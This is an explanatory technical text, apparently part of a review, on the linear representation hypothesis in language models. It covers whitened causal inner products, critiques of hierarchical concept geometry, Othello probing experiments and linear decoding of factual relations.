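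Yang and colleagues' network is far simpler than a language model, and they trained it on squared error instead of next-word prediction. But one of their predictions applies to hidden layers, which Park and colleagues' theorems don't cover. They extended their analysis to non-linear networks and proved that the non-linear step inside a layer weakens the alignment, so differences should be more parallel just before the step than just after it. They found evidence of this in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing the non-linear step also made probes transfer better to new data.

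## Testing the causal inner product with made-up concepts

In the toy model, gender had the readout direction (1, 0) and English⇒French had (1, 1), so the two directions were 45 degrees apart. Another model can have the two directions at right angles and still give every word the same probability in every context. We therefore can't infer anything about the model's behaviour from the angle alone, including whether it mixes gender with language.

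### Identical outputs, different angles

Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β. Replace every unembedding vector γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β, and every embedding vector λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new dot product is

(A⁻ᵀλ(x))ᵀ(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)ᵀγ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β.

The last term is the same for every word y, so it cancels when the model turns dot products into probabilities. Park and colleagues point out that the training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of vectors over the other.

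In the toy model, let A have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1):

| Vector | Old coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Readout direction for French | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Readout direction for gender | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Steering direction for gender | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

In the new coordinates, the readout directions are perpendicular, and the steering direction for gender is the same as its readout direction. The parallel differences remain parallel, since queen − king still equals reine − roi.

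Instead of changing the coordinates, one can change the way of measuring angles. An inner product has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix I. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if

γ̄(W)ᵀMγ̄(Z) = 0

for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z. In the toy model, the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) does this. It turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), whose dot product with (1, 0) is zero.

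The same matrix turns the readout direction (1, 0) into the steering direction (1, −1). This follows from the definition, because Mγ̄(W) meets both conditions on a steering vector. Its dot product with γ̄(W) is a squared length, and therefore positive, and its dot product with every separable γ̄(Z) is zero. In d dimensions, the steering direction is unique only if W has d − 1 separable concepts whose directions, together with its own, span the space.

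### Why existence is a weak claim

Any linearly independent set of vectors is orthogonal under some inner product. In a space with d dimensions, we can extend the set to d linearly independent vectors, write them as the columns of a matrix G, and set M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹. Then GᵀMG = I, so the vectors are perpendicular and have length one under the inner product defined by M. The original vectors could be differences between randomly chosen words. Finding an inner product that makes 27 concepts orthogonal in a space with 4,096 dimensions would therefore show almost nothing about the concepts.

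The existence claim can fail if the directions are linearly dependent. If the toy model also includes capitalisation, with direction (0, 1), then French is the sum of gender and capitalisation, since (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1). If gender is orthogonal to capitalisation, its inner product with French equals its own squared length, which cannot be zero, so gender cannot also be orthogonal to French. LLaMA-2 would certainly have such a conflict if it had more than 4,096 mutually separable concepts, each with its own direction. No study has examined close to that many, so a useful test needs a particular M, fixed before anyone looks at the concepts.

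### Estimating the inner product from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues obtain such an M from one assumption about words. If someone picks a word uniformly at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, for separable concepts W and Z, λ̄(W)ᵀγ and λ̄(Z)ᵀγ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. The assumption is about the vocabulary, where every token counts once, not ordinary text, where French passages might be mostly about men.

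Suppose a causal inner product exists, along with d mutually separable concepts whose directions span the space. The derivation then takes three steps.

1. Scale each direction to length one under M and write the directions as the columns of G. Orthogonality means that GᵀMG = I, and hence M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The steering directions are the columns of MG. Because they give uncorrelated values across the vocabulary, the matrix (MG)ᵀCov(γ)MG is diagonal. Call it D⁻¹. Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction.
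3. Since GᵀM = G⁻¹, it follows that Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. If D = I, the right side is M⁻¹, so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

Using this M amounts to rescaling the space so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions (whitening) and then taking ordinary dot products.

The diagonal matrix D contains d free positive numbers, 4,096 of them in LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them, so they set D = I. Step 3 also gives GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D, which is diagonal whatever the numbers are. If the assumptions hold, the d concepts are therefore orthogonal under Cov(γ)⁻¹ for every D, and the choice of D affects only their relative lengths and their angles with concepts outside the set. If a researcher finds that these d concepts are not orthogonal, the choice of D cannot be the reason.

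The assumption about words matters much more. If the toy model's four words are the whole vocabulary, Cov(γ)⁻¹ is four times the matrix M above, so the estimate is perfect. If "reine" is missing, the estimate becomes proportional to the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Gender and French are then 60 degrees apart, and the estimated steering direction for gender, (2, −1), also raises the odds of French. This happens because none of the three remaining words is both French and female. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has similar gaps; for example, it lacks "princess".

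Park and colleagues checked the assumption by plotting λ̄(W)ᵀγ against λ̄(Z)ᵀγ for all 32,000 tokens. The values were uncorrelated for separable concepts and correlated for concepts that are not separable. However, they had computed each steering direction as λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, so the covariance of the two plotted values is

γ̄(W)ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹Cov(γ)Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄(Z) = γ̄(W)ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄(Z).

This is the estimated inner product of the two concepts. The plot repeats the orthogonality test in another form, so it does not independently support the assumption.

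### The heatmap of 27 concepts

The orthogonality test is a heatmap of the absolute values of the estimated inner products for all 351 pairs of the 27 LLaMA-2 concepts. Most values are near zero. The larger ones form blocks, mainly among the ten verb concepts and among the four language pairs.

Part of this block structure would appear even with meaningless words. If a, b and c are perpendicular vectors of equal length, the differences b − a and c − a have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain a. The verb concepts share words in this way. For example, "adding" appears in the pairs for three of them. The language block is more informative to the extent that its word lists differ. English⇒French overlaps with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish but is nearly orthogonal to German⇒Spanish, which shares no language with it.

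Capitalisation is a small failure, because its direction overlaps noticeably with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while German capitalises all nouns. That may well be the reason, but "king", "King", "roi" and "Roi" all exist, so the two concepts are separable by their definition and the inner product of their directions should be zero. The explanation implies that the assumption about random words is wrong for this pair of concepts.

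The comparison with the ordinary dot product is better evidence, because either product could have done better. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal, which surprised Park and colleagues. But it did badly on frequent⇒infrequent, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and it missed the overlap between language pairs that share French. The whitened version improved on both. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the whitened version still captured the relations between concepts, but the ordinary dot product did not.

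Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unembedding vectors found no meaningful features unless the vectors were whitened first. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested the new prediction that whitening, if it removes distortions peculiar to each language, should make activations for one language easier to map onto those for another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the directions from the unembedding covariance brought no measurable improvement over a control with the same spectrum (the same set of stretching factors). This counts against using the estimate to align languages, though the definition of a causal inner product does not itself imply that such alignment will work.

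### Hierarchical orthogonality

Gender has two values that contrast with each other, but "animal" has no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, therefore extended the theory to features such as "is an animal". They represent each by a vector, with a definite length as well as a direction. The theory predicts that the vector for a parent category is orthogonal to the step from the parent to a child:

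ℓ(animal)ᵀ(ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0.

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tested two predictions on Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that records which nouns are kinds of which others. The first is that going from "animal" to "mammal" adds information without making the word any more or less of an animal. The second is that a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish forms the corners of a polytope, in this case a triangle.

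*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, reran the method on concepts for which the predictions should fail. They kept the original code and settings and changed the input in three ways:

- Six categories of emotion words, such as joy, sadness and anger. Words for joy were centred on zero along the sadness axis, although the critics expected opposites to have negative values.
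- Five nonsense categories, each with around a hundred unrelated words. One began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots showed the same orthogonality and the same polytopes as those for animals.
- Animal categories with random unembedding vectors in place of the trained ones. The pattern appeared again.

The emotion test is the least damaging of the three to Park and colleagues' theory. On an axis for "is sadness", the theory requires every word outside the category to be at zero, including words for joy. The test's result therefore contradicts the critics' intuition about opposites but not the theory. The other two tests are much harder to answer, because a pattern that also occurs with toasters and untrained vectors cannot be evidence of what a model has learned about animals.

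The first reason for the pattern is the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions and 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096. Whitening pushes the word vectors further apart, and if there were at least as many dimensions as words, it could make them all exactly perpendicular. Polytopes are just as easy to obtain, since a random vector in a high-dimensional space almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

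The second reason is that parent and child share words. The critics invented a vocabulary of six letters, in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a alone is a "lant". Suppose that whitening has made the letters perpendicular vectors of length one, and that the vector for a category is the average of its members. The step from blegg to lant is then

a − (a + b + c)/3 = (2a − b − c)/3.

Its dot product with the blegg vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. The invented hierarchy satisfies the prediction exactly because the average includes the letter a. A reader of the online version similarly pointed out that the animal direction is also calculated from the mammal words, so their position on the plot is unsurprising.

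Comparing true parents with wrong ones does not remove this problem. If d, e and f are "rubes", the cosine between the rube vector and the step from rube to lant is −0.5, which is clearly different from the zero for the true parent. The comparison can therefore distinguish true parents from wrong ones even if the categories are meaningless.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derived a prediction that is harder to satisfy by accident, because random vectors would have no reason to follow it. They assumed that words closer together in WordNet's tree occur together more often, and confirmed this in text. The main axes of variation among the word vectors should then separate broad branches before finer ones. For a small tree of organisms, the second axis should separate plants from animals, and the next two should separate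 birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in Gemma's unembeddings, but also in simple word vectors, so this kind of hierarchical geometry isn't specific to large language models. The result is evidence that the models learned hierarchical structure, but it doesn't require exact orthogonality.

### How far the critique reaches

The critique names both the 2023 LLaMA-2 study and the later hierarchy study, but its experiments rerun only the later one. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier and shorter version of the critique, addressed only the hierarchy study.

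The argument about dimensions does apply to the 2023 heatmap, because averaged differences between random words would also be nearly orthogonal after whitening. The many values near zero are therefore weak evidence for the theory. The argument also applies to the steering experiment, where adding the gender vector left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged. That effect depends on the same inner product, so most random directions wouldn't have affected capitalisation either. A steering vector that doesn't affect capitalisation is still useful, whether the reason is learned structure or the number of dimensions.

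The argument does not explain the leave-one-out results, in which differences such as queen − king aligned with those of other pairs for the same concept even after whitening. If whitening had made all words perpendicular, queen − king would have been perpendicular to woman − man. So the critique does little to weaken the unembedding version of the hypothesis, but it does weaken the additional claim that the angles between concepts show which concepts are separable.

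In its published form, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls the orthogonality and polytope results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Park and colleagues have not replied in the comments on the online version. Marinov and colleagues, who also repeated the heatmap for their language pairs, concede that whitening alone can produce near-orthogonality, so they concentrate on the exceptions, which tend to involve related languages. This is sensible, but after seeing the results, one can find some relation between almost any two European languages. A stricter test would list the expected exceptions beforehand and compare all the values with those from same-sized lists of random word pairs.

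### Groups, rings and other exact hierarchies

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the hierarchy method covers only concepts that a single token can name, so it cannot handle Babe Ruth as a baseball player. Gangloff (2026) applied the same estimator to activations from whole texts in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*. He used concepts from mathematics, where definitions determine which concepts include others. For example, every abelian group is a group, but some groups are not abelian.

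A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. Two other models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, then read them, and Gangloff whitened the resulting activations and estimated a vector for each concept. He computed the cosine between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child:

| Case | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Prediction of hierarchical orthogonality | 0 |
| Real parents | −0.67 to −0.68 |
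| Random unrelated concepts | −0.70 |
| Two perpendicular vectors of equal length | −0.71 |

The last row comes from a calculation. If parent and child have length one and their cosine is ρ, the dot product of the parent with the step is ρ − 1, and the length of the step is √(2 − 2ρ). Dividing the first by the second gives −√((1 − ρ)/2), which is −0.71 when ρ = 0. Real parents were barely distinguishable from random concepts. If the vectors have equal lengths, the measured values correspond to a cosine of about 0.1 between parent and child and 0.02 between unrelated concepts.

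Overlapping data may explain why the prediction held for words but failed badly for texts. In WordNet, the words for mammals are among the words for animals, whereas Gangloff's texts about abelian groups were not part of the collection about groups. Whitening may also have removed structure. With plain differences between average activations, texts about a concept scored about three quarters as high on its direct parent as the parent's own texts did, and close to zero on unrelated concepts.

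The result is strong evidence against assuming that hierarchical orthogonality will carry over from words to activations. It does not refute hierarchical orthogonality for single words at the final layer, because Gangloff used texts and earlier layers. With so few texts per concept, noise in the estimates could also have made the vectors look more perpendicular than they are.

### What survives a change of coordinates

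If training does not fix the angles between vectors, researchers need to know which claims about the vectors are safe. Yao and colleagues answer this with group actions. A group here is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, and its action describes what they do to the vectors. Researchers choose a group by deciding which transformations only redescribe the same representation. A claim about the representation is then safe only if none of these transformations changes whether it is true.

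| Permitted transformations | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Whether differences are parallel, the dimension of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, plus a shift | All of the above, and angles, cosines and orthogonality |
| Rotations and reflections, plus a shift | All of the above, and lengths, distances and the size of an intervention |

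Claims in the first row, including the subspace and unembedding versions of the hypothesis, are the strongest because they hold under the most transformations. A claim that two concepts are at right angles under the ordinary dot product belongs in the second row, and it needs a reason for excluding the other invertible matrices.

In some parts of a network, the architecture makes that exclusion impossible. An attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by their dot products. In the standard design, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. The cosines between keys can change, however, so they are not properties of the function the model computes. The same change does not affect the main activations, so it does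 not rule out claims about angles there.

The whitened inner product does better than the ordinary one. If the unembedding vectors change by A, their covariance becomes ACov(γ)Aᵀ, and

(Aγ̄)ᵀ(ACov(γ)Aᵀ)⁻¹(Aγ̄′) = γ̄ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄′.

Angles under this inner product are the same in all coordinates. This is a good reason to prefer it, but other inner products have the same property. For instance, weighting each word by its frequency in text would give a different covariance matrix and different angles, which also wouldn't depend on the coordinates. The choice between them therefore still depends on the assumption about randomly chosen words.

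Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained model has one particular set of weights and that its ordinary angles are facts about those weights. But they add that anyone who wants to generalise has to show that the angles are stable across training runs. The contrast between LLaMA-2 and Gemma-2B suggests that they may not be.

### All or none

Changing coordinates by an invertible matrix preserves a model's outputs, but other changes to its vectors might too. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which two models produce the same next-token probabilities. If the models have the same number of dimensions and one model's vectors span its whole space, an invertible matrix must connect their embeddings, and its inverse transpose must connect their unembedding differences. Otherwise, the matrices connect only the parts of the vectors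 that contribute to the dot products, and the remaining parts can differ in any way.

Suppose we add a third coordinate to the toy model, set it to zero in every embedding vector, and change the four word vectors to king (0, 0, 5), queen (1, 0, −3), roi (1, 1, 0) and reine (2, 1, 7). The dot products between embeddings and word vectors stay the same, and so do the probabilities. But queen − king is now (1, 0, −8) and reine − roi is (1, 0, 7), which point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.96. A researcher who compared the full vectors would report that gender has no common direction, even though the model behaves exactly like one in which gender has a common direction.

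The theorem that gives the paper its name concerns how a model represents questions about a text. Suppose the prompt is a text followed by "Is the text written in English?" The model represents the question linearly if the part of its final embedding that determines the answer is a fixed linear function of the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant. A linear probe on the text's embedding can then reproduce the model's relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". Marconato and colleagues proved that, if the relevant directions lie within the parts that contribute to the dot products, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have this property or none of them do.

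Under those conditions, every model with the same outputs would share a genuine failure found in one of them, so the failure could not be an accident of one training run. The theorem does not predict whether the property holds. It also requires exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained language models don't have in practice, and it applies only to final embeddings. It does not explain why researchers so often see parallel differences in the full vectors, where the outputs do not require them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions, the architecture or the training algorithm may make models with these parallel differences more likely.

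Marconato and colleagues also strengthen the test that compares the log-odds of different word pairs across contexts. If the unembedding differences of two pairs are parallel, the ratio of their log-odds must be the same in every context. They show that the converse also holds, within the part of the space that affects the outputs, so a researcher can test the unembedding version of the claim from the model's probabilities alone. If the ratio clearly changes between contexts, no choice of coordinates or inner product can make the differences parallel in that part of the space.

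## Othello boards and factual relations, where linear readouts failed

The log-odds of two words are a linear function of the final embedding vector, but no such formula holds for activations in earlier layers. Only experiments can show whether a concept has a linear readout there, and some have failed to find one. In 2022, linear probes failed to recover the board from a network trained on the game Othello. In 2023, other researchers changed the labels, and linear probes recovered the board from the same network almost perfectly. Also in 2023, a linear map recovered the capitals of countries from a language model but missed nearly all the chief executives of companies. A 2026 replication on a newer model had the same result.

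### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves such as "E3" and "D6". It had eight layers, activations with 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each tile where a player can move. The training data did not include the rules or any description of the board. After the model had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases.

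The legal moves in Othello depend on the colours of the discs, so the network might track those colours. To test this, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Their linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 per cent of tiles at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions, misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

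The linear result is worse than it sounds, because a probe can get most tiles right just by recognising the empty ones and guessing the rest. Every move fills one tile, so on average about 47 per cent of tiles are empty. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 27 per cent of tiles. Linear probes on a network with random weights were wrong on 27 to 29 per cent, so they could do little more than tell empty tiles from full ones. On the trained network, their error rate was only a few percentage points lower.

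### "Mine" instead of "black"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and changed only the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are their accuracies at the best layer:

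| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

A small example shows how new labels can make this much difference. Suppose an activation stores two numbers for each disc. The turn is +1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The ownership is +1 if the disc belongs to the player who moves next and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The colour is then the product of the two, with +1 for black and −1 for white:

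| Moves next | Disc belongs to | Turn | Ownership | Product | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| White | White | −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

The two black cases lie at opposite corners of a square, and so do the two white ones, so a straight line can classify at most three of the four correctly, as with the texts that were French or about a woman but not both. If the four cases are equally common, a probe trained in the usual way gets only half of the discs right. Black and white discs then have the same average activation, (0, 0), so the standard loss is lowest when the probe gives both numbers zero weight.

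A probe that recognises all empty tiles and gets half of the discs right scores about 73 per cent, close to the 75 per cent that Nanda and colleagues measured. Their figure is unrelated to the three cases out of four, because it includes the empty tiles.

A probe for ownership needs to read only the second number. The same probe also reads colour if the researcher tests it only on positions where Black moves next, because the turn is then always +1. Whether "black" has a linear readout in this network therefore depends on the test data, since one readout works on Black's turns and another, with the opposite sign, works on White's turns, but no single linear readout works on both.

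Nanda and colleagues' baseline for a random network is less convincing than their main result. They report an accuracy of 34 to 37 per cent, but always predicting "empty" would be right about 47 per cent of the time. This makes the gain from training look larger than it is. The comparison between the two sets of labels does not depend on this baseline.

### When a new label is a discovery

Someone determined to save the hypothesis would also change the feature after a probe failed. But the new labels could have failed too, and Nanda and colleagues tested their probes on 1,000 games held out from training, so memorisation does not explain the 99.6 per cent accuracy. More importantly, the new labels also predicted other things.

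If the network represents ownership as a direction, adding one fixed vector should turn "yours" into "mine" on every turn. Nanda and colleagues added such vectors at each layer and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move among the predictions and each legal move missing from them as an error. The edited network averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. Adding the vector for "empty" to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors instead of 2.73.

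A network that computes ownership should also have attention heads that separate the current player's moves from the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues found such heads, which switch between the odd and even moves at each step. Heads for absolute colour would always attend to the odd moves or always to the even ones.

The same vector works on every turn, which favours "mine" over "black". To always make discs black, the vector in the example would have to reverse direction every turn. The low error rates alone do not favour "mine", because changing a disc's colour and changing its owner are the same edit on any given turn, and an edit based on the non-linear probe for colour did nearly as well, with 0.12 errors.

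The relabelling would have been an ad hoc rescue of the linear claim if the researchers had tried hundreds of ways to group the positions, kept the one that a linear probe could read, and derived nothing else from it. How natural a label sounds is a poor guide to whether it is ad hoc, because "mine" means the same as "black on Black's turns and white on White's turns", which sounds contrived.

Nanda and colleagues are more doubtful that the question has an answer. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two bodies. The network then represents squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly, and they suggest that the natural choice between the two may be "in the eye of the beholder". But a defender who chooses squared distance can still make a testable prediction. Adding a fixed amount to the neuron's value should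 change the computed force exactly as the same increase in squared distance would, whatever the starting distance. If it does not, the claim of linearity fails for squared distance too.

The original finding that colour has no accurate linear readout in this network over ordinary games still holds. Anyone who needs to detect a particular human concept, such as deception, may find that it has no accurate linear readout either.

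A board representation, at least, does not seem to be unique to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features.

### What a non-linear probe computes for itself

If the network stores ownership, it may seem odd that a non-linear probe read colour with 98.7 per cent accuracy. The probe can do the multiplication itself. Its hidden units apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With two hidden units, it can compute

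ReLU(turn + ownership) + ReLU(−turn − ownership).

This sum is 2 when turn and ownership have the same sign and 0 when their signs differ, so it separates black from white in all four cases. The high score therefore shows that the activation contains enough information to compute the colour, but it doesn't show that the network does so.

Li and colleagues found that probes with more hidden units were more accurate. More hidden units also let a probe compute more, and in principle a large enough probe could reconstruct the whole board from the list of moves. They checked for this by probing the random network, which also passes on some information about the moves. On that network, the non-linear probe was wrong on 25 to 26 per cent of tiles, hardly better than the linear one. So the probe could not work out the board by itself, and the trained network must have computed most of the board state.

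Researchers needed a better guess about the features to discover the probe's multiplication. The random network could not reveal it because that network contains no ownership signal to multiply. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks would probably have missed it too, because they measure how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and multiplying two numbers requires no memorising.

A causal check tests whether the network uses the information. Li and colleagues changed the activations in small steps until their non-linear probe classified one tile as a different colour, and then let the network finish its prediction. They tried this on 1,000 boards that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 that cannot. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on the possible boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the impossible ones. The result on impossible boards is more impressive because training included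 no such boards. Both results show that the network uses the information, but they are compatible with either linear or non-linear storage, as the later success of fixed vectors showed.

Even a successful causal check does not show that the network depends on the board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes recover the full board. It may use simpler rules when the board is nearly full. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked after move 30, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

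### Additive storage that no line can read

In the Othello example, the non-linear probe did better than the linear one because the label was a product of two linear features. A non-linear probe can also do better when the label is a single feature that the network stores exactly as described in the additive version of the linearity claim.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the network stores three features as unit vectors at angles of −30, 0 and 30 degrees. Only one feature is present at a time, with a strength between 1 and 10. At strength s, the middle feature gives the activation (s, 0), and the outer two give (0.866s, −0.5s) and (0.866s, 0.5s). At strength 1.155, the outer activations are (1, −0.577) and (1, 0.577). Their midpoint is (1, 0), which is also the middle feature's activation at strength 1.

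A linear threshold divides the plane into two halves, and any half that contains the midpoint of two points must contain at least one of those points. So a threshold that correctly accepts the middle feature at strength 1 also wrongly accepts one of the outer features at strength 1.155. If the three features are equally common and all strengths are equally likely, the best linear threshold is right in about 72 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for always answering "no".

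The angle, however, identifies the middle feature without error. The feature is present whenever the activation lies within 15 degrees of the horizontal axis, which means the absolute value of the second number is less than 0.268 times the first. A probe with two hidden units can compute this. The non-linear probe does much better than a linear one, even though each feature has one fixed vector that only gets longer as the feature gets stronger. The additive version of the claim is therefore true for all three features, although the measurement version is false for the middle one.

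We can tell the two explanations apart because they predict different conditions under which a linear probe should start to work. Holding the turn fixed is enough in the Othello network, as is holding the strength fixed in the example with three angles. If every feature there has strength 1, the middle activation is (1, 0) and the outer ones have a first coordinate of 0.866, so a threshold of 0.93 on that coordinate separates them. Crowding also can't explain why the linear probe for colour fails in Othello, since a linear probe at the same layer reads ownership almost perfectly.

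Garg and colleagues proved that storing features can take far fewer dimensions than making them linearly accessible. With up to k features present at once, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to k for a non-linear procedure, but roughly with k² for linear probes. Linear probes need more dimensions because interference between features adds up. If k features push a probe's reading in the same direction, each must contribute less than about ε/k to keep the total error below ε. For an error of 0.1, overlaps must be below 0.01 with ten features present and below 0.001 with a hundred. Overlaps between random vectors shrink only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so making them ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many dimensions.

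The lower bound has to cover every arrangement of vectors, not just random ones. Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that some probe has at least 2k such interfering features, and at least k of them push its reading in the same direction. The probe fails on a text with exactly k of those features.

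Garg and colleagues' result also covers features that are either present or absent, and probes that apply a threshold or a function like ReLU to a single linear readout. So the bound still applies to a single non-linear neuron in the next layer. They leave open how much a two-layer decoder, the kind of probe Li and colleagues used, would gain.

Researchers can't use these bounds to predict whether a given probe in a given model should fail. The bounds omit constant factors, so they don't give a number of features for a model with, say, 4,096 dimensions. They also require every combination of up to k features to work, whereas researchers usually report average accuracy, so a probe can fail on a few rare combinations and still score 99 per cent. Small angles between features aren't enough to predict a failure either. In one of Garg and colleagues' constructions, the vectors of all features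 point in nearly the same direction, and linear probes still recover each feature. Recovery depends on each feature's vector being nearly perpendicular to the probes for the other features.

### Capitals and chief executives

Othello boards are simple enough for researchers to guess the right feature. Facts about the world are a harder case. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which leads from Miles Davis to the trumpet. They asked whether one linear map per relation could do the work of all the layers between a middle-layer activation for the subject and the model's answer. Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis", and o the final embedding vector after "Miles Davis plays the". The claim is that for every musician

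o ≈ βWs + b,

with the same matrix W, vector b and number β.

They calculated W from the model itself instead of training it on labelled examples. W is the matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian), which records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. They averaged the matrices and the constants for eight example subjects and applied the resulting map to new subjects. The map counts as faithful for a subject if it gives the same first token as the full model. Because the map isn't trained on the answers, it is unlikely to learn the task by itself, as a flexible probe might.

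The factor β corrects for the fact that derivatives can underestimate how much a function's output changes. For example, the S-shaped function tanh rises from −0.96 at −2 to 0.96 at 2, an average slope of 0.48, but its slope at either point is only 0.07. If the examples fell at such points, a line based on their slopes would be nearly flat and would predict much the same output for every subject. In four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the derivatives underestimated the real change by a factor of about 2.5 to 4.3. They set β to 2.25 for GPT-J, their main model.

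Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B. The table gives faithfulness in per cent for four relations, and the ranges for GPT-J cover different wordings of the prompt:

| Relation | GPT-J (Hernandez and colleagues) | OLMo-3-7B (Rohweder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 84–87 | 88 |
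| Athlete to sport | 78–81 | 95 |
| Person to occupation | 41–46 | 71 |
| Company to CEO | at most 6 | 5 |

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations and found that the map recovered the model's answer for most subjects in 48 per cent of them. They also tried a fixed offset, s + b, as in the old word analogies, which did clearly worse. So even where the map succeeds, the result supports the measurement version of the claim, with a whole matrix as the readout, and not the idea that adding the same vector to any country's representation gives its capital.

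The successful maps can recover facts that the model's output gets wrong. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the same statement again for the model to complete. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was correct in 2 per cent of cases, while the map, applied to the activation for the subject, gave the correct answer in 54 per cent. They also ran the map backwards to find edits that would change GPT-J's answer, for example to make it say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. For capitals, such edits produced the intended answer in 92 to 94 per cent of cases.

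### Facts that the model knew

Lack of knowledge does not explain the map's failure on CEOs in GPT-J, because Hernandez and colleagues tested the map only on facts that the model answered correctly. For CEOs, their text counts 69 such companies and their table gives an average of about 90 out of 298. By either count, the map missed dozens of CEOs that GPT-J could name.

Rohweder and colleagues compared the map with OLMo-3-7B's own answers, right or wrong, so the 5 per cent score for CEOs shows less about what the model knows. The score is still strikingly low, given that they tried 36 combinations of layer and β for each relation and reported the best one on the same subjects, which makes all their scores somewhat too high.

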